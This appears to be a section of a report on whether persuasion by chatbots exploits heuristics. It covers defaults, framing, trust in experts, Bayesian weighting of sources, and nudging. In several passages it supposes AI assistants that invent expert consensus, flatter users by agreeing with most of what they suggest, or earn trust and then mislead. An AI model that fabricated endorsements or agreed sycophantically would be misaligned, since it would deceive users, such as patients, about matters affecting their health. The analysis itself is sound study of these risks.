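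In another experiment, 16 residents of Munich came to the laboratory four times and repeatedly saw the same names of American cities. By the fourth session, when they compared a name they knew only from the experiment with a new one, they chose the familiar name 74% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first session fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. Both the fall and the sample are small, so this is weak evidence that familiarity made them less accurate, but the preference for familiar names is much clearer. A correction notice later stated that the studies Goldstein and Gigerenzer published in 2002 overlap with studies in their earlier publications, so the two sets don't count as independent support.

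Other researchers have found that people don't rely on recognition alone. Daniel Oppenheimer paired real cities with invented ones, and participants judged the invented cities, which they could not have recognised, to be larger. They seem to have used what they knew about the real cities. Further experiments by Newell and Fernandez, and by Richter and Späth, suggested that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Defenders of the heuristic reanalysed such results and found that about half the participants still chose the recognised object every time, even when as many as three cues favoured the other object. They also tested five models in which people weigh recognition against other information, and none predicted judgments better than the heuristic did.

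People also seem to have some sense of when recognition is worth following. In work by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of judgments about the populations of Swiss cities agreed with the recognition heuristic, but only 54% of judgments about the cities' distance from the centre of Switzerland did. Recognition predicts population well but barely predicts distance. On balance, the heuristic describes many people's choices in some tasks, but people differ widely. A rater therefore can't assume that a famous name in a chatbot's message influenced a particular reader through this heuristic.

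### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

The middle sister does better because she has a cue that the eldest can't use. Simple rules can also do better when everyone has the same information. Suppose an investor wants to divide his money among N shares. The standard mathematical method estimates each share's future return and how the shares will move together, then calculates the best mix. The alternative rule, called 1/N, puts the same amount into each share and uses no data. Gigerenzer reports a study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal in which 1/N outperformed the standard method in six of seven investment situations.

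A common way to explain such results divides a method's expected error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Imagine that many investors apply the same method, each using a different sample of past prices. The bias is the distance between their average prediction and the best possible one. The variance is how much their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is whatever nobody could have predicted. The mathematical method may have little bias, but it has to estimate many quantities from limited data, so its predictions vary with the sample. A rule that ignores the data may have a large bias, but it has no variance, because every investor gets the same answer. The simple rule predicts better when the variance it avoids is greater than the bias it adds. This is more likely when the data are scarce, the options are many and the market is unstable. With enough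 stable data, the mathematical method can predict better.

"Bias" here means a systematic departure from the best prediction, which is close to what psychologists mean by the word. A method that is biased in this sense can still make smaller errors overall than an unbiased one. So a rater who shows that a message relies on a systematic tendency in people's judgment has not yet shown that people would judge better without that tendency.

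### Defaults and framing judged by each standard

Many people keep the default, the option someone has set for them in advance. By the consistency standard, this looks like an error when changing the default is easy, since a person who prefers to donate his organs should end up registered as a donor whether the form assumes consent or refusal. Gigerenzer reports that Johnson and Goldstein found substantial effects of defaults even when changing them took no effort, which counts against the usual explanation, inertia. He also cites experiments by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein indicating that many people interpret a policy maker's choice of default as a recommendation.

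If that is how people read defaults, the charge of inconsistency is much weaker. People who see a form that assumes consent have received different advice from those who see one that assumes refusal, and it can be sensible for them to act differently. By the accuracy standard, keeping the default is a good rule when the people who set defaults know what suits the user and choose accordingly, but a bad one when they choose what suits themselves.

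The recommendation account doesn't cover every default, and Gigerenzer doesn't claim that it does. The breast cancer screening letters he criticises also set a time and place for an appointment the woman never requested, which he says exploits inertia because she may not make the effort to decline. The same letter could influence one woman because she takes the appointment as medical advice and another because she never gets round to cancelling it. To separate these effects, an evaluator could tell some users that a coin toss had chosen the default, which should remove any influence from implied advice but leave any from inertia.

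Framing raises the same question. Section 2 described how a doctor who chooses to say "90% survive" can suggest that an operation improves a patient's chances. Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose to save 200 for certain. Other participants chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of them took the gamble. The options are the same in both versions, so the majority's preferences seem to reverse for no reason.

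Gigerenzer points out that the descriptions aren't equally complete. Those of the risky programmes give every outcome, but "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 who will live. People often recommend something by mentioning only one side of it. When researchers gave both halves of the certain outcome, he reports, the framing effect disappeared, as we would expect if people had been responding to an implied recommendation. He therefore advises doctors to say both that 90% of patients are alive and that 10% are dead.

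This explains well why framing can affect intelligent people, but, as with the surgery, it doesn't make every frame safe to trust. Gigerenzer also cites a review he co-wrote of hundreds of framing studies, which found none showing that framing harmed people's health or wealth. However, we can't learn much about real losses from studies in which people make imaginary choices. Experimenters also seldom have anything to gain from a participant's answer, unlike a company that tests thousands of wordings and keeps the one that sells most.

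### An adaptive origin does not excuse an error

Some defenders of heuristics appeal to evolution as well as present accuracy. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a roulette number is more likely to come up because it hasn't come up for a while. He argues that in nature, events often do become more likely the longer they fail to happen. After five days of rain, sunshine may be overdue. Roulette wheels are an exception because their makers designed them to have no such pattern.

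Boudry and colleagues accept that this may explain why people have the tendency, but deny that it makes the gambler rational. They call the mistake a "locus shift", because it moves the credit for good design from evolution to the individual. A spider doesn't deserve credit for the geometry of its web, and a superstitious person isn't rational just because his ancestors survived by seeing patterns everywhere. Boudry and colleagues allow that the gambler's reasoning may not be a fallacy in a world without casinos, but they consider it one where casinos exist. An experienced gambler has all the evidence he needs that past spins don't affect the next one, so he is making a mistake if he still bets on overdue numbers.

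Boudry and colleagues don't reject every ecological defence. The conversational account of the Linda problem passes their test because it concerns what participants could reasonably understand from the question in front of them, not their ancestors. A fielder catches a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, and most fielders don't know that they do this. Boudry and colleagues think this unknowing use of a heuristic is neither rational nor irrational, since the fielder isn't deliberating.

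Their argument weakens the claim that casinos exploit no error because the gambler's instincts were once useful. It does much less to weaken the accuracy standard as Gigerenzer usually states it, which concerns how well a heuristic works in the environment where someone *uses* it. By that standard too, an instinct that worked for predicting the weather is a bad guide to roulette. A definition of manipulation has to settle whether the gambler is making a mistake that the casino can profit from, not whether he deserves blame for it. He may be making such a mistake even if he is acting automatically.

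Roulette also shows that a standard of accuracy must specify what should be accurate. On a fair wheel, numbers that seem overdue win as often as any others, so an evaluator who counted only winning bets would rate betting on them no worse than any other way of choosing a number. The gambler is wrong about his chances, and this mistake costs him money if it leads him to play longer or bet more.

### Which environment counts

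The accuracy standard is relative to an environment, and any situation belongs to many environments. Gigerenzer (2001) argues against the heuristics-and-biases programme that a question about a single event doesn't specify a reference class (the group of cases to compare it with), and that the answer can depend on the class chosen. The same difficulty affects his own standard. Suppose that keeping the default is the best choice for 90% of the settings in all the software a man uses, 60% of the settings in one company's apps, and 20% of that company's privacy settings. These figures are invented but plausible. When he keeps the company's default privacy setting, he is following an excellent, mediocre or terrible rule, depending on the class.

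Almost any familiar heuristic looks sound when judged over the widest class of cases, even when someone is using it to cheat people. The narrowest class contains only the case at hand, so accuracy would depend only on whether the person happened to be right this time, which is the same problem of luck that the error reading has.

When psychologists write a test, they choose the environment in which they judge a shortcut. Gigerenzer cites an analysis of 130 studies in which people's overconfidence disappeared when researchers sampled questions representatively instead of selecting them. A rule that works well elsewhere will fail on a test full of questions chosen to be surprising. But if a persuader also selects the cases in which people's rules fail, such a test may be a better guide than a representative one to what he can do to them.

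One reasonable way to choose is to assess the person's judgment separately from the conduct of whoever influences him. The man with the privacy settings can't tell that they are worse than the company's other defaults, so it makes sense to judge him by the wider class he can recognise, and by that class he is behaving sensibly. The company does know they are worse, so a rater deciding whether it is exploiting an error should use the narrower class that the company can identify, in which keeping the default usually harms the user. On this approach, someone can be exploited without being irrational. It can still be hard to get the evidence, because outsiders often can't see what a company knows about its users or how its defaults turn out for them.

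The comparison below applies the two standards to four techniques that a chatbot or an app might use. In the anchoring example, the anchor is a number unrelated to the answer, like the one on the wheel of fortune. An asking price or an expert's first estimate would be different because it may carry information about the answer.

| Technique | Does the user err by the consistency standard? | Does the user err by the accuracy standard? |
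|---|---|---|
| An app sets an option in advance | Yes, if he would also have kept the opposite setting and the choice of default told him nothing | No, where defaults usually suit users; yes, where they usually suit only the company |
| A message gives the survival rate but not the death rate | Yes, if the death rate would have changed his choice and the wording told him nothing more | No, where speakers fit the wording to the facts; yes, where they use whichever wording wins consent |
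| A message recommends a product with a famous name | No, since preferring the name he knows contradicts nothing else he believes | No, where better products become better known; yes, where fame reflects only spending on advertising |
| A message mentions an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate | Yes, if a different number would have changed his estimate | Yes, where the number pulls his estimate away from the true figure |

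## Judging appeals to expertise

By the accuracy standard, the man who trusts cardiologists about his statin is probably following a good rule. But people who sell useless remedies also claim expert support. A rater deciding whether a chatbot's appeal to experts exploits a bias needs to know how reliable the experts are and whether the listener has any way to tell.

### Why careful people rely on experts

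Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that trusting experts can be more rational than checking every claim, because someone who tried to check everything would end up with worse beliefs. He could investigate any one of the things he believes on trust, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all. Some may also be beyond him. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. If he insisted on thinking for himself about everything, he writes, his beliefs would be uninformed, crude and untested.

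Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed them spent about 60 more. Many authors of such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it, and accept the number because they trust those colleagues.

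On Hardwig's account, the patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons to believe that the drug works. That gives the patient good reasons to believe it too, even if he could never understand the cardiologist's reasons. But Hardwig denies that the patient has *evidence* for it, because learning the cardiologist's opinion doesn't make the case for the drug any stronger. This seems a strange use of the word, since the patient has learned something that bears on whether the drug works, even if the world contains no more evidence than before. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion covers the patient either way, since it allows "sound reasons" as well as trustworthy evidence.

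Hardwig concludes that people can't rationally refuse to defer to someone they accept as an expert. A patient may raise an objection, but only experts can judge whether it is a good one. Hardwig makes exceptions for experts who are lying, have an interest in the outcome or are giving in to pressure from their field. When even the best experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend judgment or, if that is impossible, admit to choosing on a nonrational basis.

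### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about cases of disagreement. He imagines a novice who has to decide which of two rival experts to believe, without time to become an expert himself, and considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

| What the novice can look at | Why it may help | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | An expert who can answer every objection, when her rival can't, probably knows more | Debating skill and coaching can create the same impression |
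| Agreement from other experts | Several people have reached the same conclusion | They may all be repeating one person |
| Credentials and ratings | People who know the field have judged the expert competent | The people who award the credentials may lack real expertise |
| Interests and biases | An expert with a reason to lie is less credible | A whole field may share a bias that outsiders can't see |
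| Track record | The expert has been right before on questions that were hard at the time | Novices can seldom find it out |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. One objection is that a novice who can't answer the expert's questions can't check the expert's answers. Goldman replies that some questions are hard only for a time. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who can't repair an engine can see that it runs once the mechanic has finished. When novices have verified a few experts this way, they also have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. A heart patient can't verify much from his own case, though, because if he takes the drug and has no second heart attack, he might not have had one without it.

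Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows who paid for a report therefore has a reason to be cautious. The gap doesn't prove that money distorted the results, because the companies may have sponsored research on better drugs.

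Goldman calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues that novices who try to choose between rival experts won't reliably reach better-justified judgments. Both works are about choosing between experts who disagree. The man with the statin only has to recognise that cardiologists know more than he does about heart drugs, which is much easier.

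### How much an expert's word is worth

Textbooks on reasoning have long listed fallacies, or types of bad argument, but some arguments of each type are perfectly good. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, compare "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with an argument that a drug is safe because a leading medical journal has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. The two arguments have the same structure, but the one about the drug is much stronger. Hahn and colleagues explain such differences with Bayes' rule, and they treat the reliability of a source in the same way. For a claim that an expert endorses, the rule gives:

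P(true | endorsed) = p · t / [p · t + (1 − p) · f]

- p is the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing from the expert.
- t is the share of true claims that the expert endorses.
- f is the share of false claims that the expert endorses.

Suppose the man thinks there is an even chance that he still needs his statin, so p is 0.5. He then hears from one of three experts, all invented, who tells him that he does:

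| Expert | True claims endorsed (t) | False claims endorsed (f) | Calculation | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 80% | 20% | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) | 0.80 |
| Barely competent | 55% | 45% | 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.225) | 0.55 |
| Endorses nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) | 0.50 |

The ratio of t to f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, determines how strongly an endorsement supports a claim. It is 4 for the competent expert and 1 for the expert who endorses nearly everything. The second expert endorses more true claims than the competent one, but his endorsement is no evidence that a claim is true, because he is just as likely to endorse a false one. The claim's probability after an endorsement also depends on its starting probability. If a claim had only a one in ten chance of being true, the competent expert's endorsement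 would raise it to about 0.31, so a sensible person could trust the expert and still think the claim was probably false.

Philosophers disagree about how competent real experts are. Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, defends the view that an expert's endorsement doesn't make a claim significantly more likely to be true, which his critic Seidel denies. One answer is unlikely to hold for every field. Astronomers predict eclipses to the minute, whereas Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's case that the expertise of mental health professionals is doubtful despite their many credentials. A rater therefore has to consider an expert's field when deciding how much weight to give an appeal to him.

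Agreement among experts can be much stronger evidence than one expert's word. If two competent experts independently tell the man that he needs the drug, their likelihood ratios multiply to 16, and the probability that he needs it rises from 0.5 to about 0.94. If the second expert only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.8. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe everything he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are. He shows that a second expert's agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Cardiologists probably meet this condition to some degree, since scientists criticise one another's work.

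In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that agreement between people who aren't independent can sometimes count as evidence, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible counterexample is a follower who never checks what his leader says but is good at choosing leaders, since his loyalty would be some evidence that the leader is reliable.

The same arithmetic can compare a crowd's opinion with an expert's. In *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema used a Bayesian model to calculate how many laypeople it takes to counter an expert, then asked participants for their own estimates. With the invented figures above, seven barely competent but independent laypeople would slightly outweigh one competent expert. If all seven had read the same article, their combined opinion might count for little more than that of one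 layperson.

In practice, nobody knows an expert's exact values of t and f, so Hahn and colleagues treat the source's reliability as another thing the listener is unsure about. Suppose the man thinks there is a 75% chance that his adviser is the competent expert and a 25% chance that he is the one who endorses nearly everything. On average, such an adviser endorses 82.5% of true claims and 37.5% of false ones, so his endorsement raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.69.

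People seem to reason roughly like this when asked to. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source combine multiplicatively, so a reliable source adds more to a strong argument than to a weak one. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a model that includes both an expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two further experiments, participants rated how convincing an expert-supported claim was, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the model.

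These experiments count against the idea that people blindly follow anyone with a title. But people can update their beliefs sensibly and still be badly wrong about who is competent, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine the estimates they start with. Being asked to rate an argument also prompts people to think about it, which they may not do when they skim a chatbot's answer.

A rater can use the same ideas without doing any arithmetic. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists questions that the philosopher Douglas Walton proposed for evaluating appeals to expert opinion, including whether the expert is credible, is an expert in the relevant field, is personally reliable and agrees with other experts. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) reconstructs Walton's questions from research on what makes experts reliable, then builds them into a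 Bayesian model. Most of the questions concern something that would change t or f.

### When people follow the source instead of the argument

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested when people rely on a source's expertise. They played 145 University of Missouri students recordings in favor of requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the exam might start the following year, when it could affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. They attributed the recording either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Each recording contained eight arguments, either strong ones based on statistics and other data or weak ones based more on quotations, opinions and examples.

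The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher scores are more favourable.

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Nonexpert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, they responded to the quality of the arguments, and the source made little difference. When it couldn't, the source mattered more, and the same weak arguments were much more persuasive coming from the commission than from the high school class.

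It is less clear that the commission's authority changed anyone's mind. A comparison group of 18 students who heard no recording scored −0.18, and only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam starting next year differed significantly from that group. Part of the gap between the sources may have come from students reacting against the high school class. The students also judged expertise partly by the arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated the author's qualifications 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The stated source made a smaller difference, with ratings of 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the class. This is close to Goldman's advice that novices can take a good performance in argument as a sign of knowledge.

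Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern with likeability. People with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unlikeable one. Her result is more worrying because likeability is usually a much worse guide to the truth than expertise.

People may defer to experts even when they care about the answer, because they can't evaluate the arguments. Petty and colleagues expected people to rely on cues such as expertise when they lack either the ability or the motivation to evaluate arguments. Unlike students, who can judge arguments about exams, the man with the statin can't judge clinical trials, however much he cares. We also can't conclude from the experiment that relying on the commission was a mistake, since there was no agreed right answer about the exam.

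### Voters who used the insurers' position

Elections offer some evidence that a cue about the source can serve people well. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians voting on five complicated insurance reform measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position on them voted much like well-informed voters.

The voters didn't have to trust the insurers to use this shortcut, because a biased source can be very informative when people know which way it is biased. A driver who thinks insurers want higher premiums can vote against whatever they support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurers endorse 20% of the measures that would suit him and 80% of those that wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, their endorsement should lower the probability that a measure suits him from 0.5 to 0.2.

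The survey didn't assign this knowledge at random, so the voters who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes. People who vote like well-informed voters may also still vote against their own interests, since well-informed voters make mistakes too. Lupia (1991) had already described how the shortcut could fail in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*. Voters who don't understand an issue can still choose as they would with full information, but when they lack certain kinds of information, rational voters can help bring about the outcome they like least. Well-funded interests can therefore manipulate the result.

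Lupia later argued in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?* that endorsements work well when endorsers face enough competition, and that voters do better when they can easily see who is paying for a campaign. Someone who gets all their political information from one chatbot has no such competition among endorsers.

### Whether trust is a reason or a heuristic

A defender of the bias-exploitation definition might reply that people who believe a competent expert are responding to a good reason, not using a heuristic. Honest appeals to expertise would then be rational persuasion, and the part of the definition about heuristics would not apply to them.

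The defender is right that trust can be a good reason, as Hardwig's argument and the calculation for the competent expert both show. But a good reason can also be a heuristic, as it is for the man with the statin. Petty and colleagues are describing how people come to hold a belief when they call expertise a "peripheral" cue, while Bayesians are describing how well supported the belief is, so both descriptions can be true of the same patient.

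The defender could say instead that trust counts as a reason only when someone has thought about whether the expert is reliable. But the experiments on exams and likeability suggest that people often rely on the source because they aren't thinking hard. On this view, the same honest sentence about statins would be rational persuasion for a patient who read it carefully and exploitation of a heuristic for one who read it in a hurry, so a rater who had only the sentence couldn't classify it.

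Trusting without reflection may also be reasonable. Goldman discusses the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that people may accept what others tell them without any evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as they have no stronger reason for doubt. If they are right, the hurried patient is justified too. Goldman doesn't settle the question, but he points out that new information can easily remove the justification. Someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed may reasonably believe a bystander describing the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. A dishonest speaker can exploit such trust by hiding the evidence that he is unreliable.

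Calling trust a reason therefore doesn't save the trigger reading of the definition, since an honest appeal to experts still triggers a heuristic.

### When an AI system deserves this kind of trust

When the health assistant reports what cardiologists think, the patient relies on the assistant as well as on the cardiologists. Suppose the cardiologists' collective view is only as reliable as the competent expert's. The assistant reports their endorsement in 95% of the cases where they have given it, and falsely claims it in 30% of the cases where they haven't. All these figures are invented. If the assistant's mistakes don't depend on whether the claim is true, it will report an endorsement for 82% of true claims and 43% of false ones. Its report should then raise the patient's probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.66, compared with 0.8 if the patient had asked the cardiologists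 directly. If the assistant falsely claimed endorsement in only 2% of the cases where the cardiologists hadn't given it, the probability would rise to about 0.79.

An AI system can also present its own judgment as authoritative, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence apply here too, with some changes. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise in people, and they are an even poorer sign in a language model, which can write fluently about almost anything. Ten copies of one model agree for much the same reason that the guru's followers do, and different models may share errors if they learned from similar text. Independent tests can partly substitute for credentials if they cover the kind of question the user is asking. Interests matter as well, because a developer may profit from what the system recommends. A user can check some of the system's track record, such as whether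 its code runs, but success with code is weak evidence that it gives good medical advice.

People seem to take an AI system's track record into account. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants conversed with either a language model or a human who tried to persuade them of an answer. A helpful track record made the language models more persuasive but had no such effect for the humans. Participants also rated the language models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than the humans.

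Trusting an adviser who has been helpful before can be sensible. But the advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among the human advisers, so people may have been worse at telling right from wrong advice from the language model. If so, a system could earn trust on easy questions and then mislead people on a hard one.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people that they are dealing with an AI is a good safeguard. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) states its main finding in its title. It cites an earlier paper by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them, because people assume that AI produced them without human help. The results may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas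 a longer message also contains arguments.

The experiment with advisers fits the view that such knowledge often matters little. Of the participants who talked to the language model, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI, but it still persuaded many of them. Of those who talked to a human, 53% thought their adviser was an AI, which is close to guessing, and this belief made no difference to how often the human persuaded them. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns labels at random, because the participants formed these beliefs themselves.

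If labelling a message as AI-written has no effect on readers, that doesn't show that they trust AI systems too much. They may have judged the message by its arguments, or thought that an AI was about as reliable as a human author, which is sometimes true. To find out whether their trust was misplaced, researchers would have to compare it with how often the system endorses true and false claims of the relevant kind. A chatbot that has learned to please its users might agree with 90% of what they suggest, whether or not it is true. A patient who asks such a chatbot to confirm his own theory about statins learns nothing from its agreement, however much medical knowledge it has.

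## Telling honest cues from misleading ones

A cardiologist and a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything can give a patient much the same cue by endorsing his drug, but only the cardiologist's endorsement is evidence about the drug. This difference suggests a way to repair the bias-exploitation definition. Influencing someone through a heuristic is acceptable if the cue carries the information that people using the heuristic rely on it for, and misleading if it doesn't.

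This distinguishes the two health assistants that had to be treated alike under the trigger reading. One reports a real medical consensus, and the other invents one. The invented consensus is a counterfeit cue, a cue that someone produces when the fact it normally indicates is absent.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini draws a similar line in *Influence*, his popular book about professional persuaders. He thinks everyone needs mental shortcuts, and he doesn't object to an advertiser who truthfully says that a toothpaste outsells its rivals, since popularity is useful evidence. He does object to people who fake the evidence, such as an advertiser who hires actors to pose as ordinary customers, or a bartender who puts his own money in the tip jar. All three rely on the same heuristic, which is to do what other people do.

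### Whether heuristics bypass reason

Someone might object that even an honest cue gets round a person's reason instead of engaging it. Philosophers have debated this mostly in connection with nudges, an idea Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous in 2008. A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter a choice, without removing options or greatly altering the costs. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they tick a box to decline. Critics say nudges are manipulative because they work through heuristics, not arguments, and so bypass people's capacity to reason.

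Thaler and Sunstein invited this criticism by justifying nudges partly with the claim that people choose badly. Gigerenzer objects to that justification, though not to nudging itself. He argues that it places the blame on individual minds and leaves out the institutions that take advantage of them. Sunstein (2024) denies that the basic point of nudging is to exploit biases. He points out that a reminder may respond to someone's inattention without exploiting it.

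In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons. For Levy, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action or belief. A mechanism responds to it appropriately if it makes the person more or less inclined to act or believe, to the degree that the consideration warrants. The person needn't be aware of this.

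Defaults are one of Levy's main examples. If people read them as recommendations, an employee who stays in the pension plan may be responding to a reason, even if he would say he just never got round to changing it. Levy makes the same point about an experiment with lung specialists. When asked whether to order a scan for a patient, 54% ordered it. When told that another doctor had already ordered the scan but it hadn't been done yet, only 29% cancelled it. The patient's symptoms were the same in both versions, so the experimenters attributed the difference to a bias. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about whether the patient needs the scan. He is surely right, although the experiment doesn't show that the specialists gave this evidence the correct weight.

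People rely more on heuristics when they are tired or distracted. This can be reasonable, even though it looks like mental laziness. Levy compares it to trusting an expert, because people who are temporarily less able to judge for themselves have more reason to go by what others seem to recommend.

Levy's account also has to cover cues that carry no information. Candidates at the top of a ballot get a small advantage, even though officials usually list the names alphabetically or draw lots. Levy agrees that a candidate's place on the ballot is no reason to vote for her. He says that a mechanism for following recommendations misfires here, because the first option on a list is often the recommended one, but the first name on a ballot isn't. Under the repaired definition, the order of names is a misleading cue, although nobody meant to mislead voters.

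Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy but thinks that talk of misfiring needs more support. An advertisement may remind people that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. To say that the mechanism has misfired, we need to know what it is and what it does when it works properly. Describing it as fast, effortless and unconscious isn't enough. The repaired definition partly avoids this problem, because a rater can ask whether a cue is informative without a full theory of the mechanism. But the rater still has to know what people take the cue to indicate.

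### Arguments mislead people too

Levy argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that explicit argument can mislead people too, so heuristics are not the source of the trouble. People tend to accept invalid arguments when they already believe the conclusion. A speaker can confuse them by giving risks as percentages instead of counts of people, and can mislead them using only true statements. Yet nobody concludes that offering people arguments is manipulative. Levy thinks we should treat nudges the same way, and call an influence manipulative when its inputs don't fit what a mechanism is designed to process, whether that mechanism is quick intuition or slow reflection.

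On this view, defining manipulation by its use of "biases and heuristics" focuses on the wrong feature. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast heuristics with conscious deliberation, but false premises in a message can mislead even a reader who deliberates carefully.

*Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy 2017) gives examples about who delivers a message, which makes them especially relevant to appeals to expertise. Children and adults look for signs that an informant is accurate and means them well. In one study Levy describes, a correction of myths about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative news channel reported it and attributed it to a conservative think tank. When the channel and think tank were liberal, conservatives' attitudes towards Obama became more negative. Another study found that Republican sources could correct myths about Obama's health reform for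 people on both sides. Levy's explanation is that these sources were speaking against their own political interests. People usually demand stronger evidence before they accept something unwelcome, so an opponent's admission suggests that the evidence is strong.

Levy calls the deliberate use of such sources a "nudge to reason" because it makes people more responsive to genuine evidence. A reader who can't check the evidence has to judge the source, so it makes sense to ask whether the source is competent and honest. This answers the possible objection that evidence has the same weight whoever reports it.

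Andreas Schmidt draws more directly on ecological rationality to defend nudging. Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* summarises his argument before criticising it. For Schmidt, a person decides rationally to the extent that her way of deciding, given her psychology, reliably achieves her ends in the type of environment she is in. A heuristic can meet this standard even if it is automatic and ignores relevant information, so a nudge that triggers it need not rely on anything irrational. A nudge can even make someone more rational by changing her surroundings so that her heuristics serve her better.

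Douglas illustrates this with a prison cafeteria whose staff put the healthiest food at eye level. People tend to choose what they notice most easily. Most prisoners want things that healthy eating promotes, such as living to see their grandchildren, so the new arrangement makes their habit more useful to them. Douglas adds that it's unclear how rational the habit is to begin with, because that depends on the environment we judge it in.

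Schmidt's standard and Levy's give different results for well-meant deception. Suppose a health app invents statements by cardiologists, but only to support drugs that its users need. Believing the statements reliably serves the users' ends, so by Schmidt's standard alone there is nothing wrong with how they decide. By Levy's standard, the app has given them bad reasons. The repaired definition needs both conditions, because a fake cue is misleading even when it has good results. Schmidt could still condemn the app on other grounds, since his argument concerns only whether nudging treats people as irrational.

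### What autonomy requires

Geoff Keeling objects that Levy hasn't shown that nudges to reason respect people's autonomy. Keeling's example is a government that requires newspapers to publish articles from a different political perspective. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy says the charge seems to be that such nudges deceive people. He replies that if the government does this secretly, the deception is wrong, just as deceiving people by argument would be. If it acts openly, he sees no disrespect, because readers can decide whether to read the articles.

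This answers the claim that nudges are *specially* suspect. But it doesn't show that every influence that engages people's reasoning respects them, and Levy himself says there are other ways to threaten autonomy. So an evaluator can't approve a message just because it addresses a mechanism that responds to reasons. In the newspaper example, readers may reasonably take an article's appearance in their usual paper as a sign that its editors thought it worth printing. If a ministry secretly ordered the editors to print it, the cue misleads readers even though their reasoning is sound.

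Parmer gives two conditions for reasoning well while being nudged. The heuristic must be a good rule for the situation, and the person must be able to depart from it when she sees a reason to. For example, someone who follows the rule of believing relevant experts might hear one on television deny that smoking causes lung cancer. If she suspects that a tobacco company pays him, she will set the rule aside, and that is part of reasoning well. Parmer concludes that a responsible designer should use heuristics that suit the situation, that draw on the person's own view of her reasons, and that she can interrupt. He calls it an open empirical question how well people can interrupt them.

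His conditions explain what is wrong with hiding the expert's salary. The expert and his opinion are real, but the viewer can't be flexible if nobody tells her the fact that would make her reconsider.

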